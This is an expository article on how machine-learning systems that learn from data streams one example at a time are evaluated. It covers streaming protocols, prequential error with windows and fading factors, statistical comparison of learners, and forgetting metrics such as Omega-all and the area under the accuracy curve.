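# Single-pass streaming evaluation: testing learners that see one example at a time under memory and time limits

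## What does a streaming test require of a learner?

Single-pass streaming evaluation tests machine-learning systems on data that arrive one item at a time. The system gets each item once, has limited memory and computing time in which to learn from it, and may have to make a prediction at any moment. In most machine learning, engineers instead collect a dataset, train a model on it for as long as they need to, and then put the model to use. That approach suits a stable problem better than it suits a telephone company whose call records keep arriving, or a robot that has to recognise an object a minute after its owner first shows it the object.

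### Basic terms

Most streaming tests use supervised learning, in which an *example* is an input paired with the right answer, called its *label*. The input might be a photograph and the label the word "cup", or the input a loan application and the label a record of whether the borrower defaulted. A learner is a model plus a procedure for changing it, and each change is an *update*. In a neural network, an update shifts the numerical weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error on the current examples. Each update achieves little, so training normally takes a great many. Engineers usually compute each one from a *mini-batch* of perhaps 10 to 256 examples and go through the whole dataset many times. One complete pass is an *epoch*.

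They also shuffle the data first. Shuffled data are close to *iid* (independent and identically distributed), meaning each example is a separate draw from the same unchanging source. Real streams seldom have this property. A video frame looks much like the one before it, so the draws are not independent, and the source itself may change. Read and Žliobaitė (2022), in *Learning from Data Streams*, define *concept drift* as an unforeseeable change in the process that generates the data. In symbols, $P_{t-1}(X,Y) \neq P_t(X,Y)$ for some step $t$, where $P_t(X,Y)$ is the joint probability of inputs and labels at that step. Seasonal temperature changes do not count as drift, because they are predictable and a good model should learn them.

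Only some kinds of drift invalidate what a learner has already learned. Cossu, Bacciu and colleagues illustrate this with credit scoring in *Don't Drift Away*. If loan applicants' incomes change over the years but a given income and credit history still carries the same risk of default, the drift is *virtual*, and what the lender learned earlier remains valid. If a change in the economy alters the risk for the same income and history, the drift is *real*, and the lender must unlearn some of what it learned.

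Neural networks learn poorly from ordered data, even when everything they learned earlier is still true. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (Cossu, Giannini and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that trains on images of the digits 0 and 1, then on 2 and 3, and so on up to 8 and 9. With ordinary training, its accuracy on the earlier digits falls to almost zero because it predicts only the most recent pair. This is called *catastrophic forgetting*, and it happens because training on new digits changes the same weights that the network used to recognize the old ones.

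Hayes, Kemker and colleagues measured the effect of example order in *New Metrics and Experimental Paradigms for Continual Learning* (2018). They gave a small neural network one pass through a set of pictures of household objects, in three different orders, and divided its accuracy at each test by that of a conventionally trained network. The average ratio was 0.881 with shuffled pictures, 0.308 with pictures sorted by class, and 0.255 when the pictures came in bursts, each showing one particular object. The dataset and the number of passes were the same each time, so the drop is explained by the order of arrival.

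The oldest remedy is *replay*, or rehearsal, in which the learner stores past examples and mixes some of them with the new ones in each update. The mixture resembles shuffled data. Hayes, Cahill and Kanan (2018) explain in *Memory Efficient Experience Replay for Streaming Learning* that researchers noticed catastrophic forgetting in the 1980s, and that the first versions of replay kept an exact copy of everything the network had seen. Later versions keep a limited store, called the *replay buffer*.

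### Three protocols

In conventional *offline training*, the learner has the complete, shuffled dataset and makes as many passes over it as its designers want before deployment.

In *incremental batch training*, the dataset comes in a sequence of large batches, $B_1, B_2, \dots, B_T$. At step $t$ the learner can access only $B_t$, and it may loop over that batch until it has learned it. *REMIND Your Neural Network to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2019) gives the usual batch size as 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Researchers commonly make each batch a separate task, such as a few new classes, so the main risk is forgetting earlier tasks. They test the learner after it finishes a batch.

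Hayes, Kemker and colleagues defined the streaming setting as incremental learning with three further constraints: each batch contains one example, the learner sees it only once, and the experimenter may evaluate the model at any time.

We can count the differences in a small example with 1,000 labelled images of ten objects, 100 of each. The offline and incremental batch learners train for 50 epochs, an arbitrary but ordinary number. The incremental batch learner gets the images in five batches, each with the images of two objects.

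| | Offline training | Incremental batch training | Streaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| What arrives | 1,000 images together | 5 batches of 200 | 1 image at a time |
| Looks at each image | 50 | 50 | 1 |
| Looks in total | 50,000 | 50,000 | 1,000 |
| Images held at once | 1,000 | 200 | 1 |
| Moments for a test | 1, after the last epoch | 5, one after each batch | 1,000, one after each image |

The incremental batch learner works under a tighter memory limit than the offline learner, but it looks at every image just as often. Only the streaming learner has to make do with a fiftieth of the practice. Replay changes the last column. If the streaming learner keeps a buffer of 50 images and combines each new image with nine stored ones, it holds 51 images at a time and its total looks rise to just under 10,000, though the stream still delivers each image once. (Whether that remains a single pass depends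 on what one allows a learner to store.)

Hayes, Cahill and Kanan trained a network on iCub World 1.0, a dataset with ten classes of household objects and about 600 training images per class. The images are frames from videos of a person moving the objects around. The researchers tested the network on the entire test set after every image it learned, or about 6,000 times in one run. They ran the experiment with the training images in four orders: shuffled, sorted by class, object by object, and object by object within each class.

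### Two lists of conditions

The conditions of a streaming test have two separate origins. One is data mining, the search for patterns in large commercial and scientific databases. *Mining High-Speed Data Streams* (Domingos and Hulten, 2000) presented VFDT, a system that builds decision trees, which classify an input through a series of simple tests. VFDT reads each example, updates its counts of how often each attribute value occurs with each class, and discards the example. It could process tens of thousands of examples per second on ordinary hardware, and Domingos and Hulten tried it on web traffic from the University of Washington's main campus.

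The reasons for such a design were practical. By the early 2000s WalMart was recording 20 million sales a day and AT&T 275 million calls, according to Domingos and Hulten (2004), in *A General Framework for Mining Massive Data Streams*, and mining one day's records could take more than a day of processor time. They drew up six requirements for a system that could keep up:

- It needs only a small, constant amount of time per record.
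- It uses a fixed amount of main memory, however many records it has seen.
- It builds its model in at most one scan of the data.
- It has a usable model ready at any point.
- Ideally, its model is equivalent or nearly identical to the one an ordinary algorithm would produce without these limits.
- Under concept drift, its model is up to date but keeps whatever has not become outdated.

The other origin is continual learning, the study of how neural networks can keep learning without forgetting. It became popular around 2017 with methods such as elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. Nearly all of this work used incremental batches. The 2018 papers by Hayes and her co-workers made the protocol stricter to suit robots. One of their examples is a child who teaches a toy robot the names of new friends and immediately tests it.

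The two lists share three conditions: a single pass, a model that is ready at any time, and a limit on memory. Hayes, Kemker and colleagues add the memory limit in their discussion, where they require memory to be independent of dataset size. Each condition excludes methods that work well in other settings.

The single-pass requirement excludes any method that needs to read the data again, even once. SLIQ and SPRINT, two decision-tree learners from the 1990s, read their data from disk about once for every level of the tree. Gunasekara, Pfahringer and colleagues point out in *Survey on Online Streaming Continual Learning* that elastic weight consolidation in its original form needs an extra pass over each task's data at the end of training. Hayes, Kemker and colleagues examined four of the best-known continual-learning methods of the time, including elastic weight consolidation, and concluded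 that none could operate under their definition.

The memory limit rules out storing every example and replaying them all, which Hayes, Cahill and Kanan found can eliminate catastrophic forgetting in a variety of streaming settings. Researchers differ on how strict the limit should be. Domingos and Hulten want a fixed amount of memory, while Cossu and colleagues, in their 2026 guide, allow memory to grow as long as it grows more slowly than the stream.

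Being ready to predict at any time is a stricter requirement than it seems. Read and Žliobaitė object that practically every predictive model can produce an output on request, so the requirement hardly distinguishes streaming from other settings. That is true if any answer will do. In the 2018 protocol, however, the experimenter tests the model after every $n$ examples and does not reveal $n$, so a learner that is accurate only after a final round of consolidation cannot schedule that round before the test.

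Only the older list requires constant time per example. This requirement excludes any learner that slows down as it sees more data, because, as Domingos and Hulten explain, such a learner will eventually fall behind. Full replay fails here as well, since the 6,000th image triggers training on all 6,000. The 2018 definition has no explicit time limit, so it allows a lot of computation per example. In the replay experiments of Hayes, Cahill and Kanan, every new image triggered one training step for each stored item. Their largest buffer held 256 items for each of ten classes, which makes 2,560 steps per image. That number is constant once the buffers are full, but it isn't small. Some later definitions also limit time. *Selective Replay Enhances Learning in Online Continual Analogical Reasoning* (2021), for example, requires models to operate under "severe memory and time constraints".

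The newer list requires examples to arrive strictly one by one, so a learner cannot collect a few hundred before processing them. The REMIND paper concedes that a system can approximate streaming by queuing small mini-batches, but methods built for large batches do not adapt easily to small ones.

The lists also differ greatly in how they treat the order of the data. Domingos and Hulten could guarantee near-equivalence with an ordinary learner only for iid data, and in 2000 they advised users to shuffle any data on disk that were not already in random order. Hayes and her co-workers mainly want to test how a learner copes with an awkward order. A learner could therefore meet the older requirements on a shuffled stream and fail badly on the same images sorted by class, as the small neural network did.

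Both lists assume, without stating it, that the correct label arrives promptly. Read and Žliobaitė, who informally surveyed contacts in banking, energy, medicine and other sectors, argue that this almost never happens automatically outside forecasting, where the passage of time reveals the answer. They regard running a fixed, labelled dataset through a single-pass learner as a "synthetic academic task", which is a fair description of image benchmarks. The robot with a human teacher is a partial exception because it receives each object's name along with the object, but a person has to be there to supply the name.

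### The vocabulary

The two communities still want different things from a learner. According to the 2026 guide, researchers in *streaming machine learning*, the descendant of data-stream mining, want the learner to adapt quickly to the current data. They usually score each prediction before the learner trains on that example, and the average of these errors is the *prequential error*. Continual learning researchers want the learner to retain what it has learned, so they test it on held-out examples from everything it has met so far. The guide proposes the name "streaming continual learning" for work that pursues both aims. The two communities also use different terminology, and the same word can refer to quite different tests.

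Read and Žliobaitė offer the most careful set of definitions:

- **Single-pass learning**: the algorithm considers each training example only at the time step when it arrives, with no buffer of past data of any kind. An update is optional.
- **Online learning**: single-pass learning with a compulsory update at every step.
- **Incremental learning**: the model may change at any time, using any number and combination of training examples, possibly from a buffer and possibly more than once.
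- **Instance-incremental learning**: an update uses at most one example per time step.
- **Batch-incremental learning**: incremental learning in which each update uses a batch of one or more examples.
- **Batch learning**: the algorithm builds a model from a batch, and afterwards the only possible change is to replace it with a newly trained one.

A data stream, on their account, is only a mode of access in which the algorithm sees one instance per time step and cannot tell which will be the last. Someone could feed a fixed dataset through such a stream repeatedly. Streaming and single-pass learning are therefore logically separate, and combining them in a test is a design choice.

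These definitions are stricter than common usage. Under them, a learner with a replay buffer is incremental but not single-pass. Neural network researchers usually restrict the stream instead. The stream delivers each example once, and the learner can revisit only the examples it has stored. With this usage, researchers can compare learners with and without a buffer on the same test and report buffer size separately.

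Elsewhere there is little agreement on terminology. In 2000, Domingos and Hulten treated "incremental", "online", "successive" and "sequential" as synonyms. The survey *Online Learning* (2018) classes incremental learning as a branch of online learning, whereas Read and Žliobaitė treat online learning as a special case of incremental learning. Hayes, Kemker and colleagues called their one-example protocol "continual learning", a term most of the field uses for training with large batches. In the replay paper, three of the same four researchers called it "streaming learning" and mentioned "single pass online learning" as an alternative.

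The term "online" causes the most trouble in practice, because many benchmarks labeled "online" never present examples one at a time. *Class Incremental Online Streaming Learning* (2021) treats streaming as the extreme case of online learning and assumes that other online methods receive many examples per step. In the 2026 guide, online continual learning means receiving a few examples at a time and training for a few iterations on each mini-batch. *MIST* (2026), a paper on streaming decision trees, also uses "online" to mean single-pass and small-batch.

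*A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation on Online Continual Learning* (2023) tested learners on new images that arrived ten at a time. Most of the methods added ten images from the replay buffer to each group, and the learner trained on every mini-batch three times on one benchmark and nine times on the other. With the 1,000 images of the worked example, the three-pass version would mean 100 deliveries instead of 1,000, three training passes over each new image before any later replay, and 100 points at which to test. This is much closer to streaming than to incremental batch training, but a learner that does well has had three times as much training on new images as a strict streaming test allows.

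Recent work still uses these terms inconsistently. *DuoCL* (Arockiaraj, Parikh and colleagues, 2026) describes its setting as a single-pass stream but uses mini-batches of 10 images for some datasets and 128 for others. In it, "offline CL" means multi-epoch training on one task after another, which is incremental batch training. But the "offline upper bound" is the accuracy of a model trained on the complete dataset in iid form, which is the more usual sense of "offline".

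## How is error measured when each example is a test first and a lesson afterwards?

Outside streaming, researchers usually estimate a model's error rate by *cross-validation*. They split the data into, say, ten parts, train a model on nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat until each part has served once as the test set. Gama, Sebastião and Rodrigues (2013), in *On evaluating stream learning algorithms*, point out that this suits datasets of limited size whose examples are iid. Streams break these conditions, so the estimate can be too high or too low.

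Splitting data at random makes error estimates too favourable when neighbouring examples resemble each other. If a researcher randomly splits the frames of a video into ten parts, almost every test frame is nearly identical to a training frame, so a model that has only memorised the training frames scores well. Repeated records of one person cause the same problem. According to *A Time-Synchronous Prequential Evaluation Framework for Next-Week Student Disengagement Prediction* (2026), splitting such data without regard to time can produce optimistic estimates.

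Real drift can make cross-validation greatly overestimate a streaming learner's error. Suppose a yes-or-no rule reverses halfway through a stream of 10,000 examples, while the inputs stay the same. Cross-validation trains every model on a mixture of the two halves, and no fixed model can classify more than half of that mixture correctly. A streaming learner that adapts within 200 examples of the reversal could still classify almost all the examples correctly.

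It is also unclear which model the estimate would describe, since a streaming learner changes slightly after every example. Training once and testing on later data doesn't help much. As Bifet, De Francisci Morales and colleagues (2015) observe in *Efficient Online Evaluation of Big Data Stream Classifiers*, the test data could come millions of examples after the training data, and a real streaming learner would have adapted in between. A researcher can instead test the current model on a hold-out set at regular intervals. This works well on a stable stream, but under drift the hold-out set has to be recent, and such data are hard to get for real datasets.

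### Predict first, then train

The standard solution comes from statistics. Dawid (1984), in *Present Position and Potential Developments*, set out the *prequential* approach, a name that combines "predictive" and "sequential". The idea is to judge a statistical method by turning it into a forecaster and checking each forecast against what happens next. For a streaming classifier, the loop runs as follows:

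1. The input $x_i$ arrives without its label.
2. The current model predicts a label, $\hat{y}_i$.
3. The true label, $y_i$, arrives.
4. The evaluator records the loss $e_i = L(y_i, \hat{y}_i)$, which in classification is usually 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a mistake.
5. The learner trains on the pair $(x_i, y_i)$, and the loop starts again with example $i+1$.

Only the order of prediction and training is essential. If the learner trained on the pair before predicting, the evaluator would be measuring how well it remembers an answer it has just received. Dawid, in *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis*, calls the rule "no peeping". (Like both lists of conditions, the loop assumes prompt labels.)

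This procedure needs no separate test set, because each example is new to the model when it is used for testing. It also avoids a bias in cross-validation, where example A can help train the model that predicts example B, while B helps train the model that predicts A. The abstract of *Prequential Analysis*, a NeurIPS tutorial, calls this "indirect substitution bias". In a prequential test, the model predicts each example after training only on earlier ones.

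Dawid added the principle, stated in *Prequential probability* (Dawid and Vovk, 1999), that a measure of a forecaster's quality should depend only on the forecasts it issued and the outcomes that followed. The measure should ignore how the forecaster arrived at those forecasts and what it would have predicted had events gone differently. A count of mistakes meets this requirement, so an evaluator can compare a decision tree, a neural network and a human weather forecaster from their logs alone, without any theory of how the data arose. However, predictions that the learner never had to make do not affect its score. If an old kind of input stops arriving, the score no longer shows whether the learner still remembers it.

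### Three ways to average the errors

The evaluator now has a growing list of losses and has to summarise it. The simplest summary is the cumulative prequential error, the average over the whole stream so far:

$$P_e(i) = \frac{1}{i}\sum_{k=1}^{i} e_k$$

Gama and colleagues recommend two alternatives that forget. One averages only the last $w$ losses, in a *sliding window*:

$$P_w(i) = \frac{1}{w}\sum_{k=i-w+1}^{i} e_k$$

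The other keeps every loss but multiplies its weight by a *fading factor* $\alpha$, slightly below 1, each time a new example arrives:

$$P_\alpha(i) = \frac{e_i + \alpha e_{i-1} + \alpha^2 e_{i-2} + \dots + \alpha^{i-1} e_1}{1 + \alpha + \alpha^2 + \dots + \alpha^{i-1}}$$

Consider a learner that makes four mistakes among its first five predictions and none afterwards. With a window of five and a fading factor of 0.9, the three averages develop like this (until the window is full, it averages whatever it holds):

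| Example | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cumulative | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Last five | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Fading, 0.9 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.29 |

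The last entry in the bottom row is the sum of the mistakes' weights, $0.9^9 + 0.9^8 + 0.9^7 + 0.9^5 \approx 1.887$, divided by the sum of all ten weights, about 6.513. The evaluator can compute this without revisiting earlier losses. It keeps two running sums, $S_i = e_i + \alpha S_{i-1}$ and $N_i = 1 + \alpha N_{i-1}$, both starting from zero, and divides $S_i$ by $N_i$. With a sliding window, it must store the last $w$ losses so that it can subtract each one as it leaves the window.

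A learner that is wrong 20% of the time still gets five independent examples in a row right about a third of the time, so the zero in the third row does not mean that the learner has become perfect. A shorter window registers change sooner but gives a noisier estimate of the error.

Fading factors involve the same trade-off, and *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) gives two formulas for it. The memory horizon, roughly how far back the average reaches, is $1/(1-\alpha)$. The effective sample size, which determines how noisy the average is, is $(1+\alpha)/(1-\alpha)$. For $\alpha = 0.999$, the memory horizon is 1,000 and the effective sample size is 1,999. The effective sample size is larger because the small weights on older losses still help to reduce noise.

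### What the cumulative figure measures

At the tenth example, the cumulative error is 0.40, although the learner's last five predictions were all correct. Earlier versions of the model made the four mistakes. While a learner is improving, the cumulative error overstates the current model's error because it includes results from when the model was worse.

The gap between the average error so far and the current model's error depends on the learning curve. Suppose the model's probability of error at step $k$ is $0.14 + 0.5/\sqrt{k}$, which approaches 14% as the learner sees more data. After 2,500 examples, the current model errs 15% of the time, but the average over all the models so far is about 16%. With a curve of this shape, the average error stays roughly twice as far above the final level as the current error does, however long the stream runs.

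Cumulative error is useful when the mistakes a system makes while learning matter. Multiplying it by the number of examples gives the total number of mistakes. A lender whose model needed 4,000 bad decisions to become accurate is worse off than one whose model needed 400, even if the two models end up identical and a hold-out test at the end would rate them equally. Dawid and Vovk include cumulative loss among their criteria for judging forecasters, with a loss function that can reflect the consequences of acting on each forecast. Someone choosing a model to deploy now should look at its recent average error instead.

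### How many examples make the figure reliable?

*Hoeffding's inequality* limits how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value. For $n$ independent observations between 0 and 1, with observed average $\bar{X}$ and expected average $\mu$,

$$\Pr\left(|\bar{X} - \mu| \geq \varepsilon\right) \leq 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

To be within one percentage point with 95% confidence, we set $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and the right-hand side to 0.05. Then $e^{-0.0002n} = 0.025$, so $n = \ln(40)/0.0002 \approx 18{,}444$, the figure that Gama and colleagues give. Halving the margin requires four times as many examples. With 1,000 examples the margin is 4.3 points, and with the ten in the table it is 43 points, so we can conclude almost nothing from the result of 0.40.

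The inequality gives a wide margin because it holds for any bounded losses. For a window of independent 0-or-1 errors, Gama and colleagues also use the normal approximation. It gives a margin of about one percentage point with 10,000 examples and about three with 1,000.

This reasoning has a gap, since the standard inequality assumes independent observations. In a prequential test, the model that predicts example 500 has been trained on the previous 499, so its errors depend on those examples. *Beating the Hold-Out* (Blum, Kalai and Langford, 1999) had already dealt with this problem under the name *progressive validation*. In that procedure, a learner starts with an ordinary training set and then works through a test set, predicting each example before adding it to the training data.

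Their argument assumes iid data. The model at step $i$ depends on earlier examples but not on example $i$, so its expected loss on that example, given the earlier ones, equals its true error rate. The difference between observed loss and true error therefore has an expected value of zero at every step, however the model has changed, and that is enough for Hoeffding's proof to work. Blum and colleagues conclude that the estimate is as trustworthy as one from a separate hold-out set of the same size, even though the learner also trains on the test examples.

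The cumulative error estimates the average true error of all the successive models. Blum and colleagues therefore state their guarantee for a predictor that picks one of those models at random for each new input. After 18,444 examples, the cumulative error is probably within one percentage point of that average, though the last model may be considerably better.

### Convergence, and what drift leaves of it

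On a stable stream, the difference between the current model's error and the average error eventually disappears. Gama and colleagues prove that the hold-out error, the cumulative prequential error and both forgetting versions all approach the *Bayes error*, the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve given that some inputs are ambiguous. The proof assumes that the source is stationary, the examples are independent, and the learner is *consistent*, meaning that with enough data its error comes arbitrarily close to the Bayes error with high probability.

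After some step $N_1$, the learner is practically as good as it will ever get. It makes only finitely many mistakes before that step, so their contribution to the cumulative error, which is an average over all $i$ steps, shrinks towards zero as $i$ grows. By the law of large numbers, the average over the later steps settles close to the best error rate the learner will reach.

The versions that forget old examples converge in a looser sense. With a window of 1,000 examples and a Bayes error of 14%, the estimate will keep fluctuating for as long as the stream lasts, with a standard deviation of about 1.1 percentage points. The theorem therefore requires a "large enough" window, and for fading factors it establishes only approximate convergence. It also requires a consistent learner, one whose error approaches the Bayes error as it sees more examples. This excludes a linear classifier on a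 problem with a curved boundary, because its error will never reach the Bayes error.

Gama and colleagues checked the result with the decision-tree learner VFDT on synthetic streams, two of which had known Bayes errors of 14% and 26%. The forgetting estimates quickly approached the hold-out estimate, and the exact window size or fading factor made little difference.

Under drift, the cumulative error may have no fixed value to converge to. It is still a correct record of past mistakes, but it can no longer be relied on to overstate the learner's current error. If a learner has an error rate of 15% over 32,000 examples and a sudden drift then raises the rate to 45%, the cumulative error a thousand examples later is only 15.9%, while the error over a window of the last 1,000 examples is 45%.

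This makes the cumulative error a poor way to detect drift. Gama and colleagues ran two versions of VFDT on four synthetic streams, each with one abrupt drift, and applied the Page-Hinkley test, a standard method for detecting a rise in an average. When the test used the cumulative error, it missed the drift in seven of the eight combinations of version and stream. In the eighth, it needed 19,698 examples on average, compared with 1,069 when the error was computed over a window of 1,000 examples and 836 when it was computed with a fading factor of 0.997. With the windowed and faded errors, the test detected the drift in nearly every run.

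They also concluded that fading factors tend to detect change faster than windows. Their measurements support this less clearly than they seem to, because a factor of 0.997 has a memory horizon of only 333 examples. A factor of 0.999 has the same horizon as a window of 1,000, and the window was faster in all eight combinations. Matched by effective sample size instead, the same factor corresponds to a window of 2,000, and each method was faster in four of the eight. The clearer advantage of fading factors is that they need almost no memory.

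The right amount to forget depends on a rate of change that nobody knows beforehand. Bifet and colleagues propose an adaptive window called ADWIN. It grows while the average loss inside it appears constant, and drops its older part when that part's average differs too much from the newer part's. The threshold for this difference shrinks with more data. At the 5% level, it is about 11 percentage points for two blocks of 1,000 losses and just under 4 for two blocks of 10,000. On a stream of a million examples, the ADWIN estimate stayed very close to a hold-out test, while a fixed window of 100 fluctuated and one of 10,000 could lag behind.

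Even with a well-chosen window, the overall error rate cannot show why it changed. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 5% of legitimate payments and 30% of fraudulent ones. If fraud rises from 10% to 50% of the stream, the overall error rises from 7.5% to 17.5%, even though the error rate within each class stays the same. Prati and de Faria therefore recommend monitoring the error within each class. In their experiments, detectors based on the overall error rate raised excess false alarms when only the class proportions shifted, but a detector based on the error within each class did not.

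### Comparing two learners

Suppose learner A finishes a stream with an error of 22.0% and learner B with 22.2%. Both saw the same examples in the same order, which removes one source of noise. But each ran only once, and chance events early in a run can have lasting effects. For example, a decision tree may choose a poor first split, or a neural network may start from poor initial weights. Repeating the run helps if the learner or the stream has a random component to vary, but a deterministic learner on a real dataset gives the same result every time.

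Researchers have often treated the individual examples as the evidence instead. *McNemar's test* ignores the examples that both learners get right or both get wrong. If $a$ is the number that only A misclassifies and $b$ the number that only B misclassifies, the size of the statistic is

$$M = \frac{(a-b)^2}{a+b}$$

and a value above 6.635 counts as significant at the 99% level. The evaluator can update both counts as the stream goes by, and Gama and colleagues recommended the test for that reason, preferably with a window or fading factor. They had noticed that on one drifting stream the version without forgetting, once past the threshold, never came back below it. They also found that different fading factors led to different verdicts.

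The deeper difficulty is that any trivial difference becomes "significant" on a long enough stream. Suppose two learners disagree on 10% of examples, and B is right in 51% of those cases. After 1,000 examples, $a = 51$ and $b = 49$, so $M = 0.04$. After a million, the counts are 51,000 and 49,000, so $M = 40$, although the difference in accuracy is still 0.2 percentage points.

Bifet and colleagues suggest running $k$ copies of each learner along the stream in parallel, with $k = 10$ in their experiments. All copies move forward together, so the order of time survives, but they receive different examples. There are three schemes:

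- **Cross-validation:** each example tests one randomly chosen copy and trains the other nine.
- **Split-validation:** each example trains one randomly chosen copy and tests the other nine.
- **Bootstrap validation:** each copy draws a random weight for each example from a Poisson distribution with mean 1. It trains on the example with that weight, or is tested on it if the weight is zero. Each copy trains on about 63% of the stream.

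In the prequential version of each scheme, each copy also predicts the examples it is about to train on. This gives ten scores per learner. The researcher can compare two learners with Wilcoxon's signed-rank test, which ranks the ten differences between their scores by size and checks whether they mostly favour one learner.

To measure false positives, Bifet and colleagues compared random forests (ensembles of decision trees) that differed only in their random seed. They used 13 real and synthetic streams. At their 5% significance level, a sound procedure should report a difference in about 5% of cases. The table shows how often the prequential versions reported a difference in these comparisons, and how often they detected a real difference, which the researchers created by corrupting 5% of one learner's predictions.

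| | Bootstrap | Cross-validation | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives, McNemar | 77% | 80% | 42% |
| False positives, Wilcoxon | 11% | 10% | 19% |
| Real differences detected, Wilcoxon | 80% | 84% | 54% |

McNemar's test fails badly here. Wilcoxon's test is much better, but even its best result is twice the nominal rate. Bifet and colleagues think this is probably because the copies learn from overlapping parts of one stream and so are not independent. Split-validation avoids the overlap, but each copy trains on only a tenth of the data. Bifet and colleagues recommend the bootstrap scheme, which took about two thirds of the computing time of cross-validation. It is awkward for a strict single-pass test because about a quarter of the weights are 2 or more, so some examples count double or triple in training.

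Two forests with different seeds may well differ slightly in accuracy on a particular stream, and if McNemar's test detects this, it is correct about those two forests. The result is an error only if the researcher takes it to show a difference between the algorithms, which would require several runs.

For the narrower claim, *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) provides a better tool, *confidence sequences*. These are intervals for the average difference between two forecasters' scores that hold at all times simultaneously. An ordinary 95% interval is valid only for a sample size fixed in advance, whereas a confidence sequence remains valid even if someone watches the stream and stops when the result looks good. The main version requires bounded scores but doesn't assume that the data are stationary or independent, so it remains valid under drift. Choe and Ramdas applied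 it to 25,165 baseball games from 2010 to 2019 and found that Las Vegas betting odds had predicted the winners better on average than FiveThirtyEight's forecasts.

Showing that one algorithm is generally better than another also requires more than one stream. *Robust Stream Classification using Time Neutralising Decision Trees* (2026) follows a common design and uses test-then-train on 24 real and semi-real streams. After every 50 examples, it records each learner's accuracy on those 50, corrected for chance agreement. It then tests whether the learners' rankings across the streams differ significantly.

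## What does testing at any moment show that testing between batches hides?

A learner can get a good prequential score while remembering only the last few examples, so researchers also pause the stream at intervals and test the learner on held-out examples of everything it has seen so far.

The two kinds of test can give very different results. Giannini, D'Andrea and Della Valle (2025), in *Don't Look Back in Anger*, ran recurrent neural networks, which process sequences, on readings from a household's electricity meter. The networks answered a yes-or-no question about each reading, such as whether power use had risen since the one before, and the question changed abruptly four times. Tested prequentially, two of the networks scored 0.70 and 0.71 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On held-out readings from all the questions so far, the network that kept training scored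 0.18, while the one that froze its old weights and added new ones after each change scored 0.51.

Ordinary forgetting may explain only part of this difference. Later questions could reverse earlier ones, and then no single set of weights could answer both correctly. The second network could also use labels that arrived during the test to choose among its frozen parts. Hold-out tests on old material are most useful where that material is still true, as with the names of household objects. *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning* (2023) notes that even there, a learner with high online accuracy can retain old material poorly.

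### Omega-all

A hold-out accuracy of 60% is hard to interpret on its own. It might be good with 200 species of bird and would be poor with two. Accuracy also tends to fall as a stream introduces new classes, even for a learner that forgets nothing, because there are more wrong answers to choose from. Hayes, Kemker and colleagues therefore compare the learner at every test with an offline model trained on all the data up to that point:

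$$\Omega_{all} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\alpha_{all,t}}{\alpha_{offline,t}}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tests, $\alpha_{all,t}$ is the streaming learner's accuracy at test $t$ on all the test data seen so far, and $\alpha_{offline,t}$ is the offline model's accuracy. A score of 1 means the streaming learner matched the offline model on average.

Suppose a learner scores 80%, 60% and 50% in three tests, while the offline model scores 90%, 80% and 75%. The ratios of the learner's score to the offline model's are 0.889, 0.750 and 0.667, and their average is 0.77. The offline model's accuracy also fell, so part of the learner's drop from 80% to 50% came from the problem getting harder.

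The score depends on the offline model as much as on the learner. If a poorly tuned offline model had reached only 80%, 70% and 65%, the same learner would have scored 0.88. Hayes, Kemker and colleagues recommend a heavily optimised network for the comparison, and note that the score can exceed 1 if the offline model does worse than the learner. This happened in the replay experiments of Hayes, Cahill and Kanan, where full replay scored 1.033 on CORe50, a dataset of object videos. Full replay involves an enormous amount of training, so the streaming network may really have been better, but in that case the offline model was not the upper limit it was meant to be.

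Because Omega-all is an average, it also hides when the failures happened. A learner that reaches 0.95 of offline accuracy in nine tests and collapses to 0.05 in the tenth scores 0.86, the same as one that reaches 0.86 every time. The difference matters to anyone deploying the model after the tenth test. The score also hides absolute accuracy, since a learner with 45% accuracy against an offline model's 50% scores the same as one with 81% against 90%. Omega-all is therefore worth reading alongside the individual accuracies.

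### The area under the accuracy curve

Koh, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Online Continual Learning on Class Incremental Blurry Task Configuration with Anytime Inference*, wanted a measure for systems that may have to answer a query at any moment, which they call *anytime inference*. They plot accuracy against the number of examples seen and take the area under the curve. If $f(n)$ is the accuracy after $n$ examples and the researcher tests after every $\Delta n$ examples, the area is

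$$A_{AUC} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} f(i\,\Delta n)\,\Delta n$$

Dividing this by the total number of examples gives the average accuracy over the stream. Consider two learners on a task of 1,000 examples, with a test after every 100. One has an accuracy of 30% at the first test and 60% at the next nine. The other stays at 20% for nine tests, then trains hard on its stored examples and reaches 60% at the tenth. Both score 60% at the end of the task, but their averages over the stream are 57% and 24%.

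Rainbow Memory, a published method that does most of its training when a task ends, behaved much like the second learner. On CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it scored 61.5% in tests at the ends of tasks, but its area under the curve was only 23.0%. The lower figure is the relevant one for a robot that has to recognise an object a minute after first seeing it.

*A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation on Online Continual Learning* used the same idea, called *average anytime accuracy*, with a test after every mini-batch. On CIFAR100, whose 100 classes arrived in 20 groups, plain replay and a variant called supervised contrastive replay finished at 28.2% and 28.3%, but averaged 36.6% and 42.1% over the whole stream. (Both averages exceed the final figures because the early tests covered few classes. Omega-all corrects for this, but the area does not.) However, the variant replayed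 118 stored images in each update while plain replay used 10, and the researchers believe this explains its good start. On their other benchmark, the variant did worse than plain replay both at the end and on average.

### The stability gap

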